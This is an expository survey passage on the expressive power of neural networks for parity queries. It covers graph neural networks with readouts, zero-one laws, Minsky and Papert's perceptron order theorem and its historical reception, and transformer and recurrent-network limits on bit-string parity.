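"The graph has an even number of nodes" is also a node query, although its answer is the same at every node of a graph. No GNN without a global readout can express it, because each node's output depends only on nearby nodes. A global sum removes that obstacle, but a sum–ReLU network still cannot express the query, for the same reason that it cannot express even degree.

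### One extra node

Adding an isolated node to a graph changes the right answer at every existing node. None of these nodes gains a neighbour, so a GNN without a readout gives each of them the same output as before, which is wrong in one of the two graphs. This is true for all weights, aggregations and combination functions, and for any number of layers or rounds.

Allowing only connected graphs helps a little. In a path of n nodes, information from one end eventually reaches the other, so a recurrent network could count the nodes. A network with L layers cannot, because it gives the end node the same value on every path with more than L nodes. On cycles, even recurrent networks fail, because colour refinement never separates a five-cycle from a six-cycle. Rosenbluth and Grohe's recurrent networks avoid this problem because every node receives the number of nodes as an input.

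### A global sum

If every node starts with the value 1, a global sum gives each node the total number of nodes, n, in one layer. A cosine unit can then find the parity of n, as it does for a degree. ReLU units cannot do this for all n, and a short version of the induction on stars proves it.

In a graph of n isolated nodes, the sum over neighbours is always 0, and all nodes have the same value after every layer. So there is only one value to follow:

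new value = comb( value, 0, n · value )

As on stars, this value is eventually polynomial after every layer, here in n, because multiplying by n and applying a ReLU network both preserve that property. The sign of the output therefore stops changing once n is large enough, but the correct answer alternates as n increases. No sum–ReLU network with a global readout can therefore express the query.

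The same induction works on complete graphs, so the result does not depend on the graphs being disconnected. The proof also covers networks that have no readout between layers but sum the final node vectors to classify the whole graph. If the readout is a mean or a maximum, n isolated nodes produce the same value for every n, so even a cosine unit cannot recover the parity.

With a limit on graph size, the folding network for even degree works here too, with n in place of the degree.

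### Infinitely long formulas

Barceló and colleagues proved in 2020 that sum networks with a readout can express every query in C², which is first-order logic restricted to two variables but with quantifiers of the form "there are at least k nodes such that". They asked whether C² also contains every first-order query that GNNs with a readout can express. Hauke and Wałęga proved in *Aggregate-Combine-Readout GNNs Are More Expressive Than Logic C2* (2025) that some of these queries are not in C².

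Their first counterexample uses directed graphs. The query is whether the edges form a strict linear order, meaning the nodes can be arranged in a line so that each has an edge to every later one. Three layers are enough to check this. The table shows the first two for the order a, b, c, d.

| Node | Incoming edges from | Layer 1: 10 to the power of their number | Layer 2: sum of their layer 1 values |
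|---|---|---|---|
| a | none | 1 | 0 |
| b | a | 10 | 1 |
| c | a, b | 100 | 11 |
| d | a, b, c | 1,000 | 111 |

The third layer uses the readout to check that the layer 1 values all differ and that each layer 2 value consists of the right number of ones. If we reverse the edge from a to c, then a, b and c form a loop in which each node has one incoming edge, and the check fails.

A C² formula cannot detect such a reversal in a long enough order. Suppose its quantifiers are nested at most ℓ deep and the largest number they count to is c. Hauke and Wałęga take an order with 2ℓc + 3 nodes and reverse the edge between the nodes just before and after the middle one. The formula still gives the same answers. For undirected graphs, they replace each directed edge with a path of three edges and label its two inner nodes to mark the direction.

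The number of nodes comes up when they allow C² formulas to be infinitely long. The formula

exactly 2 nodes, or exactly 4 nodes, or exactly 6 nodes, and so on

then defines the graphs with an even number of nodes, which no first-order formula can do. In a 2026 paper, Hauke and Wałęga, in *How Aggregation Functions Affect the Uniform Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks*, proved that sum networks with a readout and unrestricted combination functions express exactly the queries of this infinitary logic whose quantifiers have a finite nesting depth.

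The construction stores a multiset of colours in one number. In a graph with nine nodes, a node with colour number a sends 10ᵃ. If a node receives a total of 20,310, it has one neighbour with colour 1, three with colour 2 and two with colour 4. No digit can overflow, because the sum has at most nine terms. For a graph with n nodes, the base is n + 1, which each node gets from the readout.

Networks with simple layers, where the combination function is a weighted sum followed by ReLU, express less than the infinitary logic. Hauke and Wałęga prove this using computability. The logic can define the nodes whose degree lies in any set of whole numbers, including sets that no program can decide. But a program can always calculate the output of a simple network with rational weights. This proof does not involve parity. The polynomial argument adds an example that a program can easily decide but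 simple networks still cannot express.

The 2026 paper also states that without a readout, sum networks are weaker than networks with arbitrary aggregation, even if the combination functions are unrestricted. Its example is the query of whether v has a neighbour with more neighbours than v has. This example cannot be right, because two rounds of colour refinement determine the answer, so sum networks can express the query by Soeteman and colleagues' theorem.

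### Zero-one laws

Edgeless and complete graphs are rare in practice, so errors on them are weak evidence about errors on typical inputs. Zero-one laws describe large random graphs instead. In an Erdős–Rényi graph, each pair of the n nodes is joined independently with the same probability r. A property obeys a zero-one law if the probability that the graph has it approaches 0 or 1 as n grows. Logicians proved around 1970 that every first-order property obeys one. For example, with r = 1/2, the chance that some node is isolated falls from about 2% for 10 nodes to 0.004% for 20.

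The property of having an even number of nodes does not follow such a law. Its probability is 1 when n is even and 0 when n is odd, whatever r is.

Adam-Day, Iliant and Ceylan (2023) proved zero-one laws for several kinds of network that classify whole graphs in *Zero-One Laws of Graph Neural Networks*. One is the graph convolutional network (GCN), a popular design that takes a kind of average over a node and its neighbours. The nodes start with independent random vectors drawn from a distribution without heavy tails, and the number of layers is fixed.

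| Network | Activation function | Pooling of the final vectors | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and other functions with limited slope | mean | the limit must not lie on the boundary between yes and no |
| Mean, with or without readout | the same | mean | the same |
| Sum, with or without readout | constant beyond some point in both directions | mean or maximum | no unit's expected input may cancel out |

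The proof for GCNs and mean networks relies on averages varying less as they include more terms. Suppose each node starts with a random number between 0 and 1. In a graph with 5,000 nodes and r = 1/2, a node has about 2,500 neighbours, and the average of their numbers typically differs from 1/2 by about 0.006. All nodes therefore have nearly the same value after one layer, and the same reasoning applies to each later layer.

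In a sum network, the input to a unit typically grows in proportion to n. It eventually reaches the range where the activation function is constant, and the unit then has the same output at every node. ReLU never becomes constant for positive inputs, so the theorem does not cover sum–ReLU networks. The condition on the weights must hold for every possible combination of extreme outputs in the previous layer. If the activation function levels off at 0, as the clipped ReLU used for C² formulas does, those outputs can all be 0. The weighted sums are then 0 too, which violates the condition, so such a function satisfies it only in networks with one layer.

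### How soon the answers settle

Adam-Day and colleagues tested the laws on networks with random weights between −1 and 1. For each kind of network, they generated ten models with one layer, ten with two and ten with three. The activation function limited values to between −1 and 1. They ran each model on 32 random graphs of each size, with r = 1/2, and recorded how many it classified as yes.

The GCNs and mean networks had vectors of 128 numbers and graphs of up to 5,000 nodes. Each model settled on one answer, mostly by about 1,000 nodes. The sum networks, which had vectors of 64 numbers, settled more slowly, and the experiment used graphs of up to 100,000 nodes, but each model still ended with the same answer on all graphs. In further tests with GCNs, the answers also settled with ReLU, tanh and sigmoid, on sparse graphs, and on graphs in which a few nodes have very many neighbours. When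 the starting values came from a normal distribution, a few models with two or three layers had not settled by the end.

Random weights are a convenient test, but they almost never satisfy the exceptions in the theorems, and trained weights might. Suppose each node has the label p or q with equal probability, and the query is whether the graph has more p-nodes than q-nodes. For odd n the probability of a yes is exactly 1/2, and for even n it approaches 1/2, so this query obeys no zero-one law. Yet a single layer can express it, as

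clip( number of p-nodes − number of q-nodes )

The theorem for sum networks does not apply because the two expected counts cancel out. A mean network can subtract the two proportions instead, but its limit of 0 is exactly on the boundary between yes and no. So the conditions on the weights, which the 2023 paper describes as mild, exclude a simple majority vote. Without those conditions, the claim in the paper's introduction that any property a GNN uniformly expresses must obey a zero-one law is too strong.

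As graphs grow, a network close to such an exception eventually gives the same answer on almost all of them, but possibly only at sizes far beyond those in the experiments. For example, if a network outputs yes when the proportion of p-nodes exceeds that of q-nodes by more than 0.01, it outputs yes on about 46% of graphs with 100 nodes, 16% of those with 10,000 and practically none of those with a million.

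The laws also allow a network to give different answers on different large graphs. The two-layer network from the first section detects isolated nodes correctly in graphs of every size. It outputs "no" on nearly all large random graphs because almost none of them has an isolated node.

### Convergence for networks that average

The later paper *Almost Surely Asymptotically Constant Graph Neural Networks* (Adam-Day, Benedikt and colleagues, 2024) removes the condition about the boundary by studying numerical outputs, such as a predicted probability, rather than yes-or-no answers. It proves that for a wide class of networks, this output approaches a constant as the graphs grow. For any tolerance, however small, the probability that the output differs from the constant by less than that tolerance tends to 1.

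The theorem covers every network built from weighted averages and functions of limited slope, but not networks that use sum aggregation. The covered networks include mean networks, graph attention networks (which compute the weights of the average from the nodes' vectors) and graph transformers (in which every node averages over the whole graph). A network may combine these layers and may also receive, for each node, the probability that a random walk returns to it after a given number of steps.

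The graphs can be Erdős–Rényi graphs with a constant r or an r that shrinks in one of several ways, down to r = K/n, where the average degree stays near K. They can also have communities with different densities, or grow one node at a time, with each new node more likely to attach to nodes that already have many neighbours. The starting vectors must be independent and bounded. In experiments, Adam-Day and colleagues observed rapid convergence on such graphs and on some real-world graphs.

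Networks in this class therefore fail to compute parity on typical random graphs, not only on edgeless ones. A correct numerical output would alternate between 1 and 0 as n increases, but theirs converges. If the limit is not on the boundary between yes and no, then once n is large enough the network gives nearly all graphs the same answer, which is correct only for every other n. The polynomial argument for sum–ReLU networks does not cover typical graphs, because it applies only to graphs where all nodes hold the same value.

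### Why even degree needs a separate proof

Soeteman and colleagues remark that their theorem on even degree is consistent with the zero-one laws but does not follow from them. Neither the law for sum networks nor the convergence theorem covers a network that combines sum aggregation with ReLU, because the first does not apply to ReLU and the second does not apply to sum aggregation.

The law also rules out even degree for the sum networks it covers. The proof shows that in a large random graph all nodes almost certainly have the same final vector, so the network gives every node the same answer. With r = 1/2, each node has an even degree with probability exactly 1/2, so the network is wrong at about half of the nodes. This leaves out the exceptional weights, which make up a negligible share of all possible weights. A network with random weights is very unlikely to have them, but a proof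 that no network expresses a query has to cover every setting. The polynomial argument does this for both ReLU and clipped ReLU.

Random node features do not remove the limit, since the laws already assume random starting vectors. Adam-Day and colleagues conclude that sum networks with random features cannot express the property of having an even number of nodes under the conditions of their theorem. They also prove a partial converse: if a property obeys a zero-one law for r = 1/2, then for any error rate δ, a single network with random features and a readout answers correctly with probability at least 1 − δ on a random graph of any given size.

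This converse guarantees less than it may seem to. The network in the proof uses the readout to check whether the graph has more than some number N of nodes. Up to N, it uses Abboud and colleagues' construction for graphs of limited size. Beyond N, it always gives the answer that is right for nearly all large graphs. If the property is connectivity, for example, it would answer yes on every graph with more than N nodes, without using the edges.

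### Depth, width and connectivity

Connectivity thus obeys a zero-one law, but ordinary GNNs cannot express it, even with a readout, because they cannot distinguish a six-cycle from two separate triangles. Node identifiers let GNNs tell these graphs apart, and whether a network can express connectivity then depends on its size.

Without a readout, a network needs many layers to bring together information from distant nodes. To distinguish one ring of 1,000 nodes from two rings of 500, a node needs information from about 250 steps away in each direction, so the network needs about 250 layers. Each layer can also carry only a limited amount of information. *What graph neural networks cannot learn* (Loukas, 2019) shows that for several graph problems, depth times width must exceed a power of the number of nodes, where width is how many numbers each node stores. These bounds come from older theorems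 about distributed computing, where processors solve a problem together by exchanging messages with their neighbours. The dependence on graph size remains significant for some tasks that look simple, and even when an approximate answer is enough.

A simple case shows why depth and width can substitute for each other. Suppose a graph consists of two groups of 1,000 numbered nodes, with a single edge between the groups, and the network must decide whether both groups have the same pattern of internal edges. Each pattern takes 499,500 bits to describe, one for each pair of nodes. A standard theorem implies that at least this many bits must cross between the groups in the worst case. If each node stores 64 numbers of 32 bits, the connecting edge carries at most 4,096 bits per layer, counting both directions. The network therefore needs at least 122 layers, or 61 if each node stores twice as many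 numbers. A global readout adds another route between the groups, but the width also limits its capacity. The argument would fail if the numbers had unlimited precision, since one number could encode a whole pattern.

Loukas also proves that GNNs can compute anything a computer can, given enough depth and width, sufficiently powerful layers, and node attributes that tell the nodes apart. Computing the parity of the number of nodes needs very little of this capacity. A count of up to a million fits into 20 bits, and a global sum gives every node this count in one layer.

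If a graph neural network's width may grow with the graph but its depth may not, the relevant limit is the complexity class TC⁰. Grohe showed that families of networks with bounded depth and polynomial weight, using random features and a readout, can express exactly the queries in this class. TC⁰ includes parity but probably not connectivity. Every problem solvable in memory logarithmic in the input size reduces to connectivity in undirected graphs, so if such a family could decide connectivity, all those problems would be in TC⁰, which most complexity theorists consider unlikely.

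## Parity in single-layer perceptrons, 1969

In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, two mathematicians working on AI at MIT, analysed the pattern-recognising networks that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had introduced in the late 1950s. They used a polynomial in a count to prove that these networks need very large parts to compute parity. The theorem doesn't imply that neural networks in general are a dead end, but many readers took the book as proof that they were. People still disagree about how much the book contributed to the field's decline.

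### Weighted votes of small detectors

A perceptron in Minsky and Papert's sense has n inputs that are each on or off, such as the squares of a grid showing a black-and-white figure. Each of its detectors computes a 1 or 0 from some of the inputs. The perceptron outputs yes if the weighted sum of these values exceeds a threshold. Training changes only the weights and the threshold, not the detectors, which designers usually chose at random.

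Minsky and Papert limit how many inputs each detector may use, because a single detector that could compute anything from all the inputs could supply the answer by itself. Within that limit, a detector may compute any yes-or-no function, and a perceptron may have any number of detectors. A perceptron has order m if none of its detectors uses more than m inputs. The order of a query is the smallest m for which some perceptron of order m always gives the correct answer.

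Minsky and Papert (1967) had already presented most of the mathematics in a conference paper, *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, where they worked out the order of several queries.

| Query | Order |
|---|---|
| At least M inputs are on | 1 |
| Exactly M inputs are on | 2 |
| The figure is convex | at most 3 |
| The figure is in one connected piece | grows without limit as the grid grows |
| An odd number of inputs are on | n |

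A perceptron can recognise when exactly M inputs are on by using a detector for each input and one for each pair, which outputs 1 when both inputs are on. If k inputs are on, k(k − 1)/2 of the pair detectors output 1. With suitable weights, the total is −(k − M)², which is 0 when k equals M and negative otherwise. A perceptron can also recognise convex figures. Each detector outputs 1 when two particular points are in the figure but their midpoint is not, and the figure is convex if no detector outputs 1.

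### Two inputs: exclusive-or

With two inputs, "an odd number are on" means that exactly one is on, which is called exclusive-or. In a perceptron of order 1, each detector depends on only x₁ or only x₂, so the total minus the threshold has the form a·x₁ + b·x₂ + c. Suppose this expression is positive if and only if exactly one input is on.

Swapping the two inputs never changes the right answer, so b·x₁ + a·x₂ + c must also be positive in exactly the right cases. The average of two positive numbers is positive, and the average of two numbers that are zero or negative is zero or negative. We can therefore replace both a and b by their average w. The expression then depends only on the number k of active inputs:

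w·k + c

A linear function of k, the number of inputs that are on, would have to be at most 0 for k = 0, positive for k = 1 and at most 0 again for k = 2. No straight line does this, so exclusive-or does not have order 1. Adding one detector that looks at both inputs lets the perceptron compute it, since x₁ + x₂ − 2·x₁x₂ is 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise.

### Any number of inputs

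The general proof begins by simplifying the detectors. Minsky and Papert call a detector a mask if it outputs 1 exactly when all the inputs in some set are on. Every other detector can be written as a weighted sum of masks without raising the order. For example, a detector for "x₁ is on and x₂ is off" computes x₁(1 − x₂), which equals x₁ − x₁x₂, a weighted sum of the masks x₁ and x₁x₂.

Suppose a perceptron of order m, built from masks, computes parity. Rearranging the inputs doesn't change how many are active, so it doesn't change their parity. Moving the weights along with the inputs therefore gives another correct perceptron. Averaging the weights over all n! rearrangements also gives a correct perceptron, for the same reason as with two inputs. In this average, all masks that cover j inputs have the same weight wⱼ, because the rearrangements carry each of them to every other one equally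 often.

This step is a case of their group invariance theorem, which covers any finite group of rearrangements that leaves the right answer unchanged and turns every available detector into another available one. Detectors that the rearrangements turn into one another can then have equal weights. Machine-learning theorists still use the idea, as in a lemma of *Capacity of Group-invariant Linear Readouts from Equivariant Representations* (2022).

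If k inputs are on, the number of masks of size j that output 1 is the number of ways to choose j things from k, which is a polynomial of degree j in k. The total minus the threshold is therefore

P(k) = w₀ + w₁·k + w₂·k(k − 1)/2 + ... + wₘ·k(k − 1)···(k − m + 1)/m!

with the threshold included in w₀. The degree of P is at most m. To compute parity, P has to be at most 0 at k = 0, positive at 1, at most 0 at 2, and so on up to n. Subtracting a tiny constant makes all the values at even k strictly negative and leaves those at odd k positive. The new polynomial has a root between each whole number from 0 to n and the next. That makes n roots, so its degree is at least n, and m must be at least n.

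Order n is also sufficient. A mask of size k gets the weight (−2)^(k−1), so masks of sizes 1, 2 and 3 get the weights 1, −2 and 4. The table shows the total for four inputs as larger masks are added.

| Active inputs k | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masks of size 1 and 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −3 | −8 |
| With size 3 added | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| With size 4 added | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Right answer (odd?) | no | yes | no | yes | no |

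### Comparison with the star-graph proof

The proof for sum–ReLU networks also turns a network into a polynomial in a count and then compares the number of sign changes. On a star, the architecture provides the symmetry, because the same rule applies at every node and the leaves stay equal. A perceptron can weight each input differently, so Minsky and Papert have to create the symmetry by averaging.

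The two theorems also limit different things. A fixed sum–ReLU network fails only when the degree is large enough, and a modest network handles degrees up to a million. The perceptron theorem applies for any number of inputs. With ten inputs, even unlimited detectors that each read nine of them cannot compute parity. But the theorem restricts only what each detector reads. Together the detectors may cover every input, so the vote as a whole is missing no information.

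Perceptrons are also worse than sum–ReLU networks at combining answers. For three separate groups of inputs, A, B and C, the conditions "more inputs are on in A than in C" and "more inputs are on in B than in C" each have order 1. Minsky and Papert prove that the order of the two conditions joined by "and" grows without limit as the groups grow. A sum–ReLU network that has computed both answers as 0 or 1 can join them with one more unit.

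Parity remains impractical for a perceptron whose detectors are masks, even if they can cover every input. Minsky and Papert show that such a perceptron needs all 2ⁿ masks for n inputs. If the total must exceed 2 for odd counts and stay below 0 for even ones, the largest mask's weight must exceed 2ⁿ in absolute value, which is more than a million for 20 inputs. They estimate that storing the weights takes twice as much memory as listing every pattern with an even number of active inputs.

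Much of this requirement comes from using masks as detectors. *Perceptrons* also defines "Gamba perceptrons", in which each detector can take all the inputs but must itself be a weighted vote of single inputs. Such a machine is now called a network with one hidden layer. The 1967 paper gives a formula for building any function of the count from detectors for "at least 1 input is on", "at least 2 inputs are on" and so on up to n. For parity, the weights alternate between 1 and −1. If three inputs are on, the first three detectors contribute 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. So n hidden units are enough to compute parity. The order theorem still holds, because each unit takes all n inputs.

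### What the book said about more layers

Near the end of the book, Minsky and Papert briefly discussed networks with more layers, but they did not prove that such networks were useless. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) examines this passage closely. Minsky and Papert saw no reason to suppose that the perceptron's attractive features, such as its learning theorem, would carry over to many layers. They called it an important research problem to confirm or reject "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and allowed that someone might yet find a powerful convergence theorem.

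The book's tone encouraged a harsher reading. In the introduction, Minsky and Papert dismiss most of the writing on perceptrons as "without scientific value". They also point out, fairly, that Rosenblatt's training procedure was known to find correct weights eventually if any exist, but trying every possible setting would also find them, so what matters is how long it takes. They say they do not oppose learning machines and expect perceptrons to learn well when the detectors suit the task.

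David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt at Cornell, objected to parity as a test in a 1970 review. He argued that people cannot see whether a newspaper photograph has an even number of dots either, and that Rosenblatt wanted to approximate human perception. He added that perceptron researchers regarded the single-layer machine as a "temporary handhold" on the way to richer networks. Bernard Widrow, who led a rival neural-network project at Stanford, told Olazaran that the mathematics was good but largely irrelevant to the more complicated networks already under study.

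Block's argument about human vision is reasonable for a model of perception, but weaker for a general-purpose machine, since an ordinary program can compute parity with almost no memory. The objection about layers is stronger, but in 1969 neither side had an effective way to train several layers, and Block could offer only promising signs.

### Whether the book caused the decline

Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* repeats the familiar account that the book marked the start of an "AI winter". Minsky encouraged this view. In a 1981 profile, he said there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons, "but our book put a stop to those", and that ten years then passed without another significant one. Stephen Grossberg, who worked on neural networks throughout that period, recalled the "dampening effects" of Minsky and Papert's opposition.

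Neural-network research was losing funding and researchers before *Perceptrons* appeared in 1969, so the book alone does not explain the field's decline. Olazaran found that the neural-network group at the Stanford Research Institute ran out of funding in 1966 and moved into robotics. By 1969, Widrow had spent several years applying a learning method to antennas and telephone systems instead of neural networks. Marvin Denicoff, who managed research funding at the US Office of Naval Research, said that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before the book appeared. A colleague at Cornell blamed the Mansfield Amendment, which required military research funded from the 1970 budget to have direct military relevance. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

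These facts show that the book did not begin the decline, but its arguments could still have helped cause it. Minsky and Papert had been criticising perceptrons in public for years, and Olazaran says that many of their arguments were well known by the mid-1960s and contributed to the crisis. He describes the book as the "last push". In a later article in *Social Studies of Science*, he argues that people came to believe the proofs had discredited the whole approach because of the rise of symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as symbols and explicit rules. Symbolic AI had the support of the main funders and benefited from rapid progress in digital computers.

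Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, admits to "some hostility" behind the research, which he says was partly driven by seeing money and effort wasted on misguided applications. But he says that more than half of the book reports things perceptrons can do, and that researchers looking for one universal mechanism took the limits of perceptrons to be limits of all neural networks. As Olazaran points out, Papert wrote this during the revival of neural networks, when he had reason to distance himself from that conclusion. Minsky's boast is biased the other way, and it leaves out the work of Grossberg, Teuvo Kohonen and others in the 1970s. Most plausibly, the book hastened and helped to justify a decline already under way, though we cannot know how the field would have fared without it.

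### Backpropagation and the 1988 epilogue

In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published experiments with backpropagation, which calculates how a small change to each weight in every layer would affect the error and adjusts the weights accordingly. One network learned exclusive-or after 2,232 training steps, 558 for each of the four possible input patterns. Another, with four hidden units, learned the parity of four inputs after 45,200 steps, 2,825 for each of the 16 patterns.

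Olazaran contrasts their optimism with the epilogue that Minsky and Papert added to the book in 1988. There they asked of the 45,200 steps, "Is this a good result or a bad result?" and replied that nobody could tell without knowing why the network needed so many. They expected such methods to perform worse on larger problems. Papert suggested that the new theories might rest "on quicksand" because all the demonstrations were so small. The worry about scale was reasonable in 1988, but the later success of very large networks trained by backpropagation has shown that the extension to many layers was far from sterile.

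The theorems are unaffected; as Minsky insisted in a later online comment, almost all of the book concerns whether suitable weights exist, not how to find them. The four-input network is consistent with the parity theorem because its hidden units can take all four inputs. Minsky overstates that theorem when he says in his summary that many units must take every input, since the construction with masks has only one that does.

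He also claimed that extra layers extend what a network can recognise only if the network grows exponentially, and that deciding whether a figure is connected takes about as many layers as there are points. The first claim fails for parity, because n hidden units are enough to compute the parity of n inputs. He admitted that he had no proof of the second, and it is false. A network can record which pairs of points are joined by a path of one step within the figure, then by a path of at most two steps, then four, and so on, checking every possible midpoint each time. On a grid of 100 by 100 squares, 14 doublings cover every path, which takes about 30 layers rather than 10,000. Each doubling takes roughly a trillion units, which is impractical, but that number grows as the cube of the number of points, not exponentially.

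## Parity of a bit string in transformers and linear recurrent networks

A perceptron has a fixed number of inputs, but a language model must accept sequences of any length. To solve parity, such a model must use one fixed set of weights to compute whether the number of ones in any string of zeros and ones is even or odd. The string 1011, for example, has three ones, so its parity is odd. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, process all positions of a string at once. Linear recurrent networks, which need less computation on long texts, read the string from left to right and keep a state of fixed size. Both architectures can express parity, but the transformer's confidence in its answer falls as the string grows, and most linear recurrent networks are designed in a way that excludes the necessary weights.

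### How much one symbol can change

A transformer stores a vector at each position, which at first encodes the symbol there and the position's number. In each layer, every position computes a score for every position from their two vectors. Softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, each proportional to e raised to its score. The position then takes the weighted average of all the vectors, and a small feedforward network combines this average with the position's own vector. This averaging is called attention, and each layer usually has several attention "heads" that average with different weights. A layer resembles a GNN layer on a complete graph with a weighted mean as aggregation, except that the position numbers distinguish the nodes. The final vector at one chosen position gives the answer.

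Hahn (2019) based a theorem in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* on the fact that each symbol in a long string has little effect on an average. If all scores are equal, attention over n bits with k ones gives k/n, and changing one bit changes the result by 1/n. Unequal scores can favour some positions, but with fixed parameters and bounded position encodings, all scores lie between −A and A for some constant A, so no position gets an attention weight above e^(2A)/(n − 1). For A = 2, this limit is 5.5% in a string of 1,000 symbols and 0.0055% in a string of a million.

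Hahn traces the effect of changing one symbol through the layers. The vector at the changed position may move by a fixed amount. Every other position gives that vector a weight of about 1/n, so its own vector moves by at most a constant divided by n. The feedforward network can magnify this difference only by a limited factor. In the next layer, the changes at the other positions also enter the average, but because the weights add up to 1, they contribute at most a constant divided by n. The number of layers is fixed, so the constants multiply only a fixed number of times. The final output therefore moves by at most C/n for some constant C, even though the correct answer flips between even and odd.

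For long strings, the network must therefore give nearly the same probability to "even" on two strings with opposite answers. Hahn concludes that its cross-entropy approaches that of guessing. Cross-entropy measures how little probability a model gives to the right answers. On a balanced yes-or-no question, it is 1 bit per answer for a coin flip and almost 0 for a confident right answer. Hahn notes that the theorem does not rule out a network that is right every time by a tiny margin, and that proving a limit on accuracy for the related task of evaluating logical formulas would settle a major open problem in complexity theory.

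For hard attention, where each head reads only the position with the highest score, Hahn does prove that transformers give wrong answers. The proof fixes a small share of the input symbols so that they attract the attention of every head. The output then depends on at most c of the remaining symbols, where c does not grow with the string length n. In a long enough string, at least one remaining symbol therefore has no effect on the output, although changing it changes the parity. In 1984, Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser used the idea of fixing some inputs to prove that circuits of "and", "or" and "not" gates with bounded depth and polynomial size cannot compute parity. Proofs about such circuits do not seem to carry over to networks that compute with real numbers, so Hahn developed a new way to show that suitable symbols to fix always exist.

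### A transformer that recognises parity

*Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) settled the open question about soft attention by writing out the weights of a transformer that always computes parity correctly. The transformer has two layers with two heads each and uses vectors of nine numbers. Its input has an extra start symbol at position 0, which is included in the length n. The encoding of position i contains i/n and a number that is 1 if i is even and −1 if i is odd.

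The first layer uses equal attention weights to compute k/n, where k is the number of ones, and 1/n. The feedforward network at position i then computes

( ReLU(k − i − 1) − 2·ReLU(k − i) + ReLU(k − i + 1) ) / n

This is 1/n at position k and 0 at every other position, so the network has marked the position whose number is the count of 1s. For 1011, that is position 3.

| Position i | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
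|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | start | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Even or odd position | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Mark, times n | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the second layer, one head gives more weight to odd positions and the other to even ones. Each head takes a weighted average of the marks, and the network subtracts the second average from the first to get s, which is positive if the marked position is odd and negative if it is even. If the attention scores are 1 and −1, s is about 0.075 for 1011, which a sigmoid turns into a probability of 0.519 for "odd". For 1010, s is about −0.050 and the probability is 0.488.

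The polynomial argument against sum–ReLU networks does not apply here because the position encoding already alternates between 1 and −1, so the ReLU units only have to look up the entry at position k. The numbered leaves on a star graph helped in a similar way.

The weights are the same for all string lengths, but the encoding changes with the length because it includes the entry i/n. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025) gives a three-layer construction without this dependence.

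### Margins and layer normalisation

Chiang and Cholak's transformer does not contradict Hahn's theorem, because its margin shrinks as the string gets longer. For even n, s is ±2·tanh(c)/n², where c is the size of the scores in the second layer. With c = 1 and n = 1,000, the probability of the right answer is about 0.5000004. In tests on strings of up to 1,000 symbols, the network made no errors, but its cross-entropy quickly approached 1 bit. So whether a transformer of this kind can recognise parity depends on whether any probability above one half counts as a yes. Even under that lenient rule, sum–ReLU networks fail on even degree.

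Layer normalisation, a standard part of transformers, can restore the margin. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides the result by their standard deviation. Chiang and Cholak add a layer that reduces the vector to s, −s and zeros. After normalisation, the first entry has the same sign as s and a fixed magnitude, however small s was. The output weights can then make the answer as confident as desired at every length. Hahn's proof does not cover this step because it assumes that each operation magnifies small differences by only a limited factor.

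In practice, software adds a small constant ε to the variance before taking the square root, to prevent division by zero. With a typical ε of 0.00001, normalisation multiplies a tiny s by at most 1/√0.00001, about 316. One such layer therefore increases the margin at any given length, but the margin still tends to zero as the string grows. Hahn's theorem thus applies to transformers as people build them, though it limits their confidence rather than their accuracy.

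The theorem also covers every other question whose answer can depend on a single symbol, such as whether a string starts with a 1. For a string of length n, Chiang and Cholak's transformer for that question gives the first symbol an attention weight of e^c/(e^c + n − 1). With c = 1, this is 23% for n = 10 and 0.27% for n = 1,000. If the network multiplies all attention scores by the natural logarithm of n, the weight becomes n/(2n − 1), which never falls below one half. The scores then grow with the length of the string, so Hahn's proof no longer applies.

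### What a fixed number of layers allows

A different kind of limit comes from the number of layers, which doesn't grow with the length of the string. If the numbers inside a transformer have at most about log n digits, everything it can compute in one pass belongs to TC⁰, the class of bounded-depth threshold circuits that also appeared in Grohe's theorem on families of GNNs. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal analysed such transformers in a 2023 paper. Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn note in *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (2024) that TC⁰ also contains everything that state-space models, a family of linear recurrent networks, can compute.

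TC⁰ includes parity, because the parity network with one hidden layer from the previous section is a threshold circuit with two levels and about n gates. Threshold circuits can therefore compute parity at bounded depth, unlike the circuits of "and", "or" and "not" gates in the 1984 proof, which cannot count in a single step.

Fixed depth probably is an obstacle for some other tasks. Suppose a string describes a sequence of rearrangements of five cups, and the task is to find where each cup ends up. Under a standard conjecture, no family of TC⁰ circuits can do this for sequences of every length, so neither can a transformer in one pass. Parity is the same task with two cups, where 1 means "swap them" and 0 means "leave them". The order of the moves does not matter with two cups, so a network can count the swaps. Shortcuts that fit into TC⁰ also exist for three and four cups.

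### Writing down a running bit

Chain of thought, the intermediate text that a language model writes and reads back before it answers, removes the limit on sequential steps. The model runs through all its layers again for each new symbol it writes, and each run can use what earlier runs wrote. To compute parity, the model only needs to write one bit for each input symbol. The bit starts at 0, flips whenever the symbol is 1, and otherwise stays the same.

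| Symbol read | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit before | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bit written | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last result is 1, so 1011 has an odd number of ones. Each step depends on only two bits, the previous result and the next symbol, so no step needs the total count. The same method works for five cups if the model writes down the whole arrangement after each move. Any task that a machine with a fixed number of states can do in n steps becomes n small lookups.

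The model still has to attend to the right two positions in a growing text. Hahn's bound implies that ordinary attention with fixed weights spreads out as the text gets longer, so the margin of each lookup shrinks too. Scaling the attention scores by log n prevents this, as it does when looking up the first symbol of a string.

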